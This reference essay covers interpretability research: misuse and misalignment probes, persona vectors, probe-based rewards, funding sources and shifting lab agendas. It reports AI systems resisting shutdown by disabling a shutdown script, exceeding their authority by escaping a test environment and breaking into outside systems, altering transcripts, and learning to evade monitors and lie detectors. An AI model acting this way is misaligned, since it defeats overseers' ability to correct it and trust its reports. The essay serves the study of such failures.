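Reflection AI, which develops open models, has published a probe for its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) split long conversations with AI agents into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text.

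That gap overstates the probe's advantage. Alfano and colleagues set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, but the probe raised more false alarms on individual chunks (10.8% against 7.2%). On whole conversations, the two were almost equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs, which helps if a company wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment. The probe was also trained on more than a million labelled chunks, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt.

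The experiment also gives a realistic estimate of how much the probe slows the model. With 64 people using the model at once, the probe slowed output by 4.8% when it shared the model's four graphics processors. Adding a fifth processor reduced the slowdown to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware. Waiting for each score before releasing text also causes delays that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

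Companies also use probes to watch for misbehaviour by their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes. Later layers include an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and human responders. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by cheating at a task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating.

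Probes are interpretability's clearest success inside AI companies. The teams at Anthropic and Google both cite a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used linear probes to study what a network's intermediate layers contain. On this reference's scale, that work counts as *inspiring* and *adopted*, but it is harder to call *needed*, because engineers already trained small classifiers on larger networks' activations.

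The newer probes also explain less than the original linear ones, which at least give researchers a direction to examine. Reflection AI's probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters, and Google used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to search for some of its probe designs. These companies have adopted a tool from interpretability without needing the explanations it was meant to provide.

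### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced the method in 2025 and concentrated on three traits: malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to invent facts. The procedure is largely automatic:

1. A researcher describes the trait in words. A language model then writes questions, along with pairs of instructions that encourage or discourage the trait.
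2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and another model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait.
3. As in ordinary steering, the vector is the difference in average activations between answers that show the trait and answers that don't.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many datasets, some with flawed answers. The distance that training moved the activations along each vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also use the vectors to screen data before training for examples likely to cause such a shift.

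The vectors can also prevent the change. During fine-tuning, the researchers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations. Suppose the model could fit some flawed data by moving three units towards sycophancy. If the researchers supply those three units, the weights need to change less to fit the data. Removing the vector after training then removes most of the sycophancy. In the researchers' experiments, this method damaged the models' general knowledge less than steering them away from the trait after training.

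### Internal features as a reward

Goodfire has gone further and used signals from inside a model as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing the answers that score well. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), its researchers tried to stop Google's Gemma 3 12B from inventing facts. One set of probes flagged claims the model had probably made up. The model then tried to correct or withdraw them, and other probes scored its attempts.

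With the whole procedure in place, the model was 58% less likely to invent facts, and its scores on standard benchmarks held steady. If 20 of every 100 claims had been false before, about 8 would be false afterwards. The method is attractive because probes take little enough compute to score every attempt, whereas judging open-ended answers normally requires human experts or a large language model with a search engine.

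This is a real use of interpretability to build a model, but a developer could have trained Gemma with a different reward. The 58% is relative only to the original model, and the fair comparison is with an equally expensive run that uses an ordinary judge.

### Can a company train on a signal and still trust it?

Some safety researchers object to using internal signals in training at all. A probe for deception is useful because deceptive answers normally produce a recognisable pattern of activations. If training rewards a low score on the probe, the model can become honest, or it can go on giving deceptive answers with a different pattern of activations that the probe doesn't detect.

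Something similar happened with written reasoning in 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

One reply is that the danger depends on where the signal comes from. Goodfire ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn wording that misleads the probes, so this defence is only partial. The persona-vector method avoids the problem by not rewarding the model for a low score.

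Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) provide some direct evidence. They used a lie detector that reads activations to help label answers for training. With one common training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when training kept the model close to its original version. This suggests that the objection applies when the detector is weak and training changes the model a lot, but not in general.

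These experiments used models much smaller than the ones companies sell, and a more capable model might evade a probe in ways these models didn't find. Alfano and colleagues want to test probe scores as a training signal, but they leave open whether a probe would stay reliable against a model that tries to evade it, especially if training also uses the probe's scores.

### Checking models or building them

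Nearly all documented uses of interpretability in leading products are checks. Anthropic audits its models' activations before release, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run probes alongside deployed models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. These checks don't make a model more capable, but cheaper safeguards can make it practical to release a capable model that would otherwise be too risky or expensive.

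The published record probably exaggerates this pattern, because outsiders see only what companies choose to publish. A company gains goodwill by describing a safety audit, but it may lose an advantage over competitors by describing a better training method. Companies can also choose which audits to describe in system cards and leave out methods that found nothing.

Even outsiders with unusual access may not get to examine a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability.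 The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

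## Who funds interpretability research, and for what reasons

AI companies fund their own interpretability teams and mostly don't publish the budgets. Governments, charities and investors more often state how much they are spending and why. The reasons matter as much as the amounts, because funding is evidence of influence if funders pay because interpretability has already improved models, but only of demand for such research, and perhaps of earlier research falling short, if they pay because nobody understands the models. Some funders also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, which can justify a grant even if the research has only a small chance of success.

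Funders' stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Officials write calls for proposals partly to justify a budget, and a company that announces an investment is advertising. But applicants shape their projects to fit a call, so its wording matters even if it is partly for show.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began planning a programme on explainable AI in 2015. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. Research teams started work in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021.

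DARPA's stated reason for its explainable AI programme was that machine learning models are "opaque, non-intuitive, and difficult for people to understand" (Gunning, 2017, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). David Gunning, who created the programme and ran it until 2019, listed questions that a user of such a model can't answer, including when to trust it and how to correct an error. One intended user was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system recommended investigating some activity. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the aim as systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust, which includes knowing when not to trust them.

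The planners assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep networks were usually the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were usually the least accurate and the easiest to explain. DARPA therefore funded three approaches: models built to be interpretable, deep networks that also produce explanations, and simple models that approximate a trained black-box model. Eleven teams developed these techniques, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

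In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers and evaluator report that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment without supervision, many presumably online. This is an achievement in a field where most papers include no test on people. DARPA had wanted every team to work on one of two shared problems in the second phase but let them choose their own, which makes their results hard to compare. The psychologists described how explanation works but did not produce the computational model they had promised.

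The retrospective also makes one claim about mainstream machine learning. It reports evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, contrary to the assumed trade-off. The proposed reason is that explanations provide extra supervision. For example, a network learning to identify birds from photographs might also have to name the feature that distinguishes each species. If it recognizes the species from the background, it makes an error on the second task, which training can correct. The authors add that this benefit may not always occur and that much work remains to find out when it does.

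They also write that the programme "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research on explainable AI. This claim is plausible, but they ran the programme themselves. LIME, still one of the two methods developers use most, appeared in 2016, before DARPA's teams had started.

Individual researchers are easier to follow. Some of DARPA's teams worked on network dissection, which matches single units in an image network to visual concepts such as "tree" or "door", and on its extension to image generators. David Bau, who led the development of both methods, later worked on the fact editor ROME and became head of a national facility for studying large models. DARPA's support may have mattered to his career, but nobody can say whether the later work would have happened without it.

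The programme's total cost is uncertain. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, says its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. Twelve contracts of that size would total about $96 million, but there is no reason to think they were all the same size.

### A shared facility for large models

Most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that this excludes many of the powerful commercial models whose safety motivates the research. Even when a developer releases the weights, running a very large model takes more GPUs than most university groups have.

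In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared platform that lets researchers run experiments on large models and see their internal computations. According to NSF, academic researchers had no such facility at the time. The platform uses DeltaAI, a cluster that had yet to launch when NSF announced the grant, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. DeltaAI is part of NSF's wider computing portfolio, so the $9 million doesn't cover the full cost of the research.

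NSF and Northeastern University gave reasons similar to DARPA's. The university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* calls trained networks black boxes "even to programmers". Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, added a reason that didn't exist in 2016: "Chatbots have transformed society's relationship with AI." Neither argument depends on interpretability having improved any model.

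The Northeastern University (2024) announcement used ChatGPT and Gemini as its examples of black boxes. NDIF makes large open models much easier to study, but ChatGPT and Gemini are closed, so it can't reveal their internal computations unless OpenAI and Google provide the weights.

The grant also pays for training. HigherGov, a database of government awards, describes online modules, course materials and workshops developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. These could spread interpretability methods to people in other fields, though the effect would be slow to appear in citation counts. The Northeastern team has also released NNsight, a software library for experiments that read or change a model's activations. So far, the grant's clearest result is wider access to interpretability methods.

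### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan justified its support for interpretability by saying that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). This makes models hard to predict, which, according to the plan, could keep the military from using AI where lives are at stake.

The plan recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. IAPS, a policy institute, notes that the government also intended to include these subjects in a forthcoming national strategy for AI research. Breaking Defense describes another proposal, for "AI hackathons" in which outsiders look for weaknesses in AI systems. Plans of this kind make recommendations but don't provide money.

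In January 2026, DARPA, NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. In June the three organisers published *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to the DARPA-led programme. *AI Forge* invites university teams to propose fast-paced projects and offers them access to the largest models and enough computing power to study them. That access could remove the obstacle that NDIF can't.

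The interpretability part of the guide has five challenges:

1. **Causes.** Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and use them to predict how a model will behave under stress.
2. **Long failures.** Trace a failure that follows many steps of interaction, without access to the model's internals.
3. **Automation.** Generate explanations automatically for different kinds of user, and keep checking that they are true.
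4. **Agents.** Explain a whole sequence of actions by an AI agent, including its plans, its use of tools and its memory.
5. **Science.** Evaluate AI-generated research on subjects where the AI knows more than human experts do.

Funding labelled "interpretability" can thus pay for quite different work. The second challenge rules out looking inside the model, so it would count as interpretability and analysis but not as mechanistic interpretability. Most of the fifth concerns how to judge scientific results, which isn't interpretability by this reference's definition. Interpretability work can also appear under other labels. Under a separate heading, DARPA lists activation steering as a possible tool for controlling agents, so a count of interpretability grants would miss it.

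DARPA is funding interpretability research to make it more useful in practice, because it thinks the field still falls short. In its guide, DARPA describes many current methods as merely correlational and says that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". It credits academic researchers with a promising start on causal methods, but wants to turn their "proofs-of-concept" into something an operator can rely on.

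AI Forge is too new to judge by its results. No reliable figure exists for how much of its money will go to interpretability, because that depends on which projects the agencies choose.

### Britain and the European Union

In 2019, the European Research Council began funding a project on explaining AI decisions, led by the Italian computer scientist Fosca Giannotti, with about €2.5 million. The stated reason was that black-box systems make decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, that nobody can justify to them. Data protection law was part of the background, and the AI Act has since added explicit duties for high-risk systems. The EU's broader research programmes also fund "trustworthy AI", but transparency is only one of its aims, so the share spent on interpretability is hard to separate.

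Britain's main recent programme has a different aim, which is to keep very capable AI systems under human control. The government's AI Security Institute launched this programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from several sources, including Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. Interpretability is one of many research approaches it funds. Because the partners contribute to the same fund, adding the British total to each partner's own spending would count some money twice.

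### Charitable funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. In 2021, it invited proposals for research on aligning deep learning systems with human intentions, with interpretability as one of four areas. It was concerned about the risk from future systems far more capable than those of the time. A funder with this concern doesn't need evidence that interpretability improves today's products.

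A larger call followed in February 2025, when Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million within five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Several of these concerned model internals, including activation monitoring, the search for better feature representations, and benchmarks for interpretability. One covered applications of methods that use a model's internals. This suggests that Open Philanthropy considered it an open question whether such methods are useful, since funders don't usually pay for demonstrations that they think researchers have already provided.

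The $40 million is only an upper bound on interpretability funding, because the call covered topics from jailbreaks to theory and set no budget for each area.

In the same month, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety, though only part of this pays for interpretability. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-founded the charity, has since invested in the interpretability company Goodfire, so he has funded the field both as a donor and as an investor who hopes for a profit.

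### Goodfire's investors

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round and Anthropic took part. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, although the method was still unproven. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures instead stresses that customers want to understand and control the AI systems they buy.

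The timing gives some reason to doubt that results attracted this money. In its announcement, Goodfire credited its researchers with pioneering sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but one month earlier Google DeepMind's team had published disappointing results from its tests of SAEs and made them a lower priority. Investors may have agreed to terms before those results were published. They may also have cared more about the researchers than about any single method, since Goodfire emphasized the researchers' earlier jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

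At least one investor says the people involved influenced its decision to invest. Work-Bench, a venture capital firm, says it had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, which did not work on interpretability.

In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence, in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts its total funding at $209 million. The company had more results to show this time. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* cites a language model that invents half as many facts, a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease found inside a biological model, and work with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

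These results make the second round better evidence for influence than the first, though Goodfire chose and described them itself. The biomarkers contribute to medicine without changing how anyone builds models. But the company also says it is putting more effort into training, and it sells a platform that customers can use to shape and monitor their own models. Investors who believed that account were paying for interpretability as a way of building AI, which was not the main purpose of any government programme described here.

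A company's valuation reflects what investors think it could earn one day and how much they want to own part of any promising AI company.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, describes a possible acquisition of Goodfire at four times that valuation or more. OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The breaches presumably include the July break-in at Hugging Face.

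A second article, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, reports that the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

The two articles show that the companies talked, but not that they agreed on a purchase. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. This is a working relationship, but it isn't clear whether it came out of the talks, and none of these sources gives a figure for any payment by OpenAI.

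If the talks were still going on, Goodfire would have a conflict of interest, because it would be assessing a company that might buy it. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

The episode is the strongest sign so far that a leading developer might spend heavily on interpretability work from outside the company. It also shows how two motives can combine, since OpenAI had a costly failure that it couldn't explain and turned to a company that claimed to have tools for explaining failures. Exploring a $5 billion offer is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected a lot from those tools than making one would have been, because large companies explore many purchases that they never make.

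### How the sums compare

There is no reliable figure for total spending on interpretability research. The largest item is probably the salaries and computing costs of teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which the companies don't report separately. Many public programmes fund interpretability together with other subjects, and some of the money appears in more than one funder's accounts. Individual sums can still give an idea of scale.

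| Spending | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One team in DARPA's explainable AI programme | Close to $8 million | Four years |
| NSF's grant for NDIF | $9 million | Awarded in 2024 |
| One NSF institute for AI and computer networks | $20 million | Five years |
| An addition by Congress to DARPA's AI research | $25 million | Fiscal year 2019 |
| NSF's data systems for AI-driven science | $83 million | Announced in 2026 |
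| All investment in Goodfire | $209 million | To February 2026 |
| Eleven NSF institutes for AI research | $220 million | Announced in 2021 |

The figures for the institutes come from Northeastern University's *Northeastern Part of New NSF Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. The figure for data systems comes from Morgridge Institute for Research's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation's future data backbone* (2026), and Congress's addition is from DARPA's budget documents (2019).

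NDIF received about 4% of what NSF committed to the eleven institutes, and less than half as much as the institute that studies AI for computer networks. That is modest for a facility meant to serve the whole country. The comparison is rough, though, because an institute pays many researchers for years, while NDIF mainly provides equipment to researchers funded by other grants.

Private investment is far larger. Stanford HAI estimated private investment in American AI companies at about $109 billion in 2024. The total Goodfire had raised by February 2026 equals about 0.2% of that. Investors' money also pays for data centres, sales staff and much else, so neither figure measures research spending. Still, the figures make it very unlikely that interpretability accounts for more than a small part of what the industry spends.

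### Why the money came

The funders' own words suggest the following pattern. The judgements in the table are this reference's, based on the reasons each funder stresses.

| Funder | Models are opaque and widely used | Fear of catastrophe | Interpretability already useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 2016 | Main reason | Little sign | Early methods only |
| NSF, for NDIF | Main reason | Little sign | Little sign |
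| AI Action Plan and AI Forge | Main reason, for military use | Some, in the part on control | Promising academic work |
| Alignment Project | Secondary | Main reason | Unclear |
| Open Philanthropy | Secondary | Main reason | Still to be shown |
| Goodfire's investors, 2025 | Main reason | Some | A bet on future results |
| Goodfire's investors, 2026 | Main reason | Some | Several results |

The most common reason for funding interpretability research is that neural networks are opaque, but opacity alone doesn't explain the timing. Neural networks were just as hard to understand in the 1990s, when few people outside research depended on them. Their use has since spread, and funding has followed at each step. DARPA's managers trace their programme to the advances in deep learning after 2012. NSF's grant came about eighteen months after the release of ChatGPT, and AI Forge came as AI systems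 were entering military use.

Fear of catastrophe explains why the charities and the British programme fund this research, but it is a poor explanation for DARPA's first programme. DARPA's managers knew of the idea, since they recall that the press in 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence. But the typical user they had in mind was an analyst faced with a confusing recommendation. By 2021, the managers wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had become "a distant curiosity".

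The two motives have since become harder to separate. AI Forge calls for containment that would hold even if an AI agent turned out to be untrustworthy, and for keeping meaningful human control over future, more capable systems. Five years earlier, that language was much more typical of AI safety charities than of defence officials. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* likewise argues for federal funding on the combined grounds that models are opaque, that they have high-stakes uses, and that AI may equal or surpass people within a decade.

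The third explanation, that interpretability had proved useful, has the weakest support before 2026. Public funders mostly described a problem and hoped for a solution. Some, such as DARPA in the AI Forge guide, cited the field's weaknesses as part of their case for funding it. In May 2026, three months after investors valued Goodfire at more than a billion dollars, Orgad and colleagues wrote of "mounting concern" about the field's lack of practical impact.

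Results did play some part in funding decisions. Opacity gives funders a reason to act, but to choose interpretability over, say, better testing or simpler models, they also need some sign that the research could work. Before DARPA's planners issued their call in August 2016, they had seen LIME and the tool that Zeiler and Fergus built to look inside image networks. AI Forge reports that causal methods had worked in academic experiments. These results suggested that interpretability research was promising, but they aren't evidence that it had already changed mainstream machine learning.

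### Whether findings have redirected other research money

A stronger claim is that interpretability findings have changed what funders pay for elsewhere in machine learning. Evidence for this would be a case where a funder learned something about how models work and then moved money from one kind of model, dataset or training method to another.

The public calls provide almost no evidence that interpretability findings influence funding for mainstream machine learning. DARPA's first explainability programme paid machine learning researchers to build different kinds of models, such as deep networks that explain their answers. Explainability was also one of the aims of DARPA's general AI campaign of more than $2 billion, announced in 2018. In both cases, DARPA acted because it wanted explainable models, not because of a discovery about how models work.

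AI Forge explicitly aims to redirect investment by the leading AI companies. It argues that national security problems such as interpretability remain "underfunded and under-explored" because they bring no quick profit, and it wants universities to do the risky early research so that companies will then invest in these subjects. DARPA has managed something like this before. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) recalls that DARPA projects of 2003 and 2004 preceded Siri and today's self-driving cars. But AI Forge's strategy assumes that companies aren't yet investing enough, so for now it is closer to evidence against redirection than for it.

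Government purchasing could have a larger effect than grants. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that federal agencies give priority to interpretable AI when they buy systems. Companies that wanted those contracts would then have a reason to change their products and pay for the research required. Even if the government adopted this proposal, though, the research funding would result from a policy goal, as with the AI Act.

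The better evidence comes from inside companies. Nvidia spent a mainstream budget training its largest Nemotron 3 model, whose architecture derives partly from work on induction heads. Nvidia would presumably have trained a large model anyway, so this work influenced the choice of architecture but not the size of the budget.

Anthropic's misuse probes have a more measurable effect because they sharply reduce the computation its safeguards need, which frees computing power for other uses. This lowers running costs, but there is no evidence that Anthropic spent the savings on a different kind of research.

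If OpenAI bought Goodfire for more than $5 billion, the price would be much larger than any of these sums, but the purchase would mainly show that OpenAI wanted interpretability. It would count as redirection only if it changed how OpenAI spends the rest of its research budget, for example by moving computing power from ordinary training runs to training guided by internal features.

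## How mainstream machine learning shapes interpretability research

Mainstream machine learning clearly influences interpretability research, although interpretability findings have redirected little of the money spent on the rest of machine learning. Interpretability researchers study models that other people build, so each new kind of model changes what they have to explain, and some older methods don't work on it.

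David Bau also wrote his dissertation on networks that generate images before turning to language models with ROME. Researchers across the field seem to favor language models too, since mechanistic work was much more common at a 2025 language conference than at a computer vision one.

### From image networks to language models

Image networks suited early interpretability research because researchers could make pictures of what a neuron responded to. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus built a tool that traced an activation back to pixels. Later tools started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until a chosen neuron responded strongly.

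This approach didn't carry over to BERT, which many researchers had turned to by 2019, because words can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers instead used probes and maps of where each attention head put its attention. These maps helped two groups notice that many of BERT's heads were effectively doing nothing.

Explaining a network one neuron at a time, another practice from the study of image models, worked poorly on large language models. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how well they could explain the neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was superposition, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features before studying them.

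Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that this detour was largely unnecessary. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found the original example of superposition in InceptionV1, an image network, where a car detector seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata has now retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

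Engineers introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn. If the result holds up, mainstream machine learning unintentionally made image networks easier to interpret.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole account a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also leave much unexplained about how the neurons together produce an answer.

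### Models that reason at length

Many models now write pages of reasoning before they answer. Most mechanistic methods explain a single *forward pass*, which is one run through the model's layers to produce the next token. But a reasoning model may make thousands of forward passes, and after each one it picks a token partly at random.

In a December 2025 guide to research directions, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why older methods fail on models that write out their reasoning. Researchers often calculate how a tiny change in one activation would affect the output, but they can't carry that calculation through the random choice of a token. Each chosen token also becomes part of the input to every later pass, so a circuit would need one part for the model writing "wait" and another for "wait" already being in the text. Editing the reasoning can also make the model behave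 in ways it normally wouldn't.

The team's partial replacement treats sentences as the steps to study. To measure how much one sentence matters:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and do the same.
3. Subtract the first share of correct answers from the second.

If 40 of the first 100 answers are correct and 75 of the second 100, the sentence raised the chance of a correct answer by 35 percentage points. With 100 runs each, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so finding small effects takes many more runs. Reasoning models have thus led a mechanistic interpretability team to adopt methods like this one, which uses only text and doesn't examine the model's internals.

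The next change may be harder to deal with, because some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind thinks developers will probably move to such models eventually, which would make it impossible to check a model by reading its reasoning. But the team sees limited scope for useful work now, because it can't tell which experimental models resemble the ones developers will adopt. The timing of this research therefore depends largely on mainstream developers.

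Probes have remained in use through all these changes because they need only activations and labels. But Google's probes did not work on long prompts until Google changed how they combine scores.

Better models also give interpretability researchers better tools, which researchers working on BERT in 2019 did not have. The 2023 OpenAI project used language models to explain neurons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further and trained copies of the model under study to describe its activations in words. Google DeepMind has used language models to search the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behaviour.

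### Which models outsiders can study

Anyone who can use a model can run the sentence test on it if the developer shows the model's reasoning and lets users restart it partway. In practice, probes, SAEs, steering and circuit analysis require the model's weights, so researchers outside the leading companies can use these methods only on models whose weights the developer has chosen to release.

Most of the controlled tests of interpretability methods used GPT-2, GPT-J, Gemma 2 or Llama, all of which have downloadable weights. AxBench took its concepts from labels for Gemma 2's SAE features, so Google's decision to release that model also influenced which concepts the paper tested.

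Cammarata's work also depends on open releases, covering Qwen3-32B and, in less detail, Kimi K3. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's research on neurons but points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures. The pseudonymous writer thinks at least some of it probably does.

Even a large company can't look inside a competitor's model. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with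 this clarification. Nanda and colleagues write that they can't really investigate why, because those models are closed.

Researchers have found some ways around the problem. One is to train an open model to show the behaviour of interest, such as recognising tests, and study it there. Another is to run a closed model's answers through an open one. Google DeepMind describes a project that did this with answers from Grok-4 and other models, using SAEs on the open model's activations. The project found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. This method can reveal patterns in Grok-4's answers, but not how Grok-4 produces them.

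Companies can also invite outsiders to study their models. OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire and three other assessors provides a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and sets rules on scope, disputes and publication. This gives them access to the models that matter most, but the company decides who is invited. Anthropic published the training code for its method for describing activations, along with versions for popular open models. Outsiders can use the method without an invitation, but not on Claude.

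### Google DeepMind's change of agenda

In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published a joint agenda for mechanistic interpretability (Sharkey et al., 2025). Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and David Bau all co-wrote it, but before the end of 2026 the three had publicly set out quite different priorities.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was the first to change direction, in December 2025. The researchers gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks, partly because they were disappointed with progress, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they judged mainly by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. The accuracy improved, but the researchers didn't know how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. They learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks,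 where the results were often poor.

They also list obstacles to reverse-engineering in general. One is *self-repair*, where a researcher switches off a component and others compensate, so the experiment understates what that component does. Another is that models increasingly act as agents over many steps, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace.

The other reason was that researchers could study behaviour that had been mostly theoretical. By 2025, models recognised when they were being tested, cheated on tasks and sometimes seemed to deceive. Researchers could also train a model to have a hidden goal, then check whether an interpretability method revealed it.

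The team now organises its work around *proxy tasks*, experiments on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones. For evaluation awareness, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The long-term aim is to be able to tell whether future models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend.
2. One step towards this is to stop models from behaving differently when they notice a test.
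3. The proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model.
4. The researchers then have to check that the model's behaviour changed because it no longer recognised the test, and not because the intervention disrupted something else.

The team tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading a model's reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) arrives in two to five years.

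Nanda put the case more bluntly in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post. The main example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Nanda thought the ambitious work had been useless, while a direction from a single pair of prompts had succeeded. That judgment is too harsh, because the SAE features that Anthropic subtracted also had an effect, though they did no better than the simple direction despite years of work on SAEs.

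The team has also widened its scope. It used to study a model's internals to understand the model. It now also accepts work that uses internals to control a model without trying to understand it, and work that tries to understand a model from its text alone. Nanda and colleagues say this is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't mind what it is called.

### Anthropic's change of agenda

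Anthropic's team announced a similar move on 3 December 2026. Its main programme had been to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey gives a new horizon of at most 18 months, much shorter than Google DeepMind's ten years. The two main applications are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

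Lindsey's reasons are mostly about demand for interpretability. Anthropic wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, explain it afterwards, and predict how training will affect later models.

Recent incidents have made it more urgent to explain why models act as they do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic blames operational security failures and two faults in the models, including motivated reasoning. That diagnosis is partly a claim about how a model reached its decision, and the model's own written account of that process may be unreliable.

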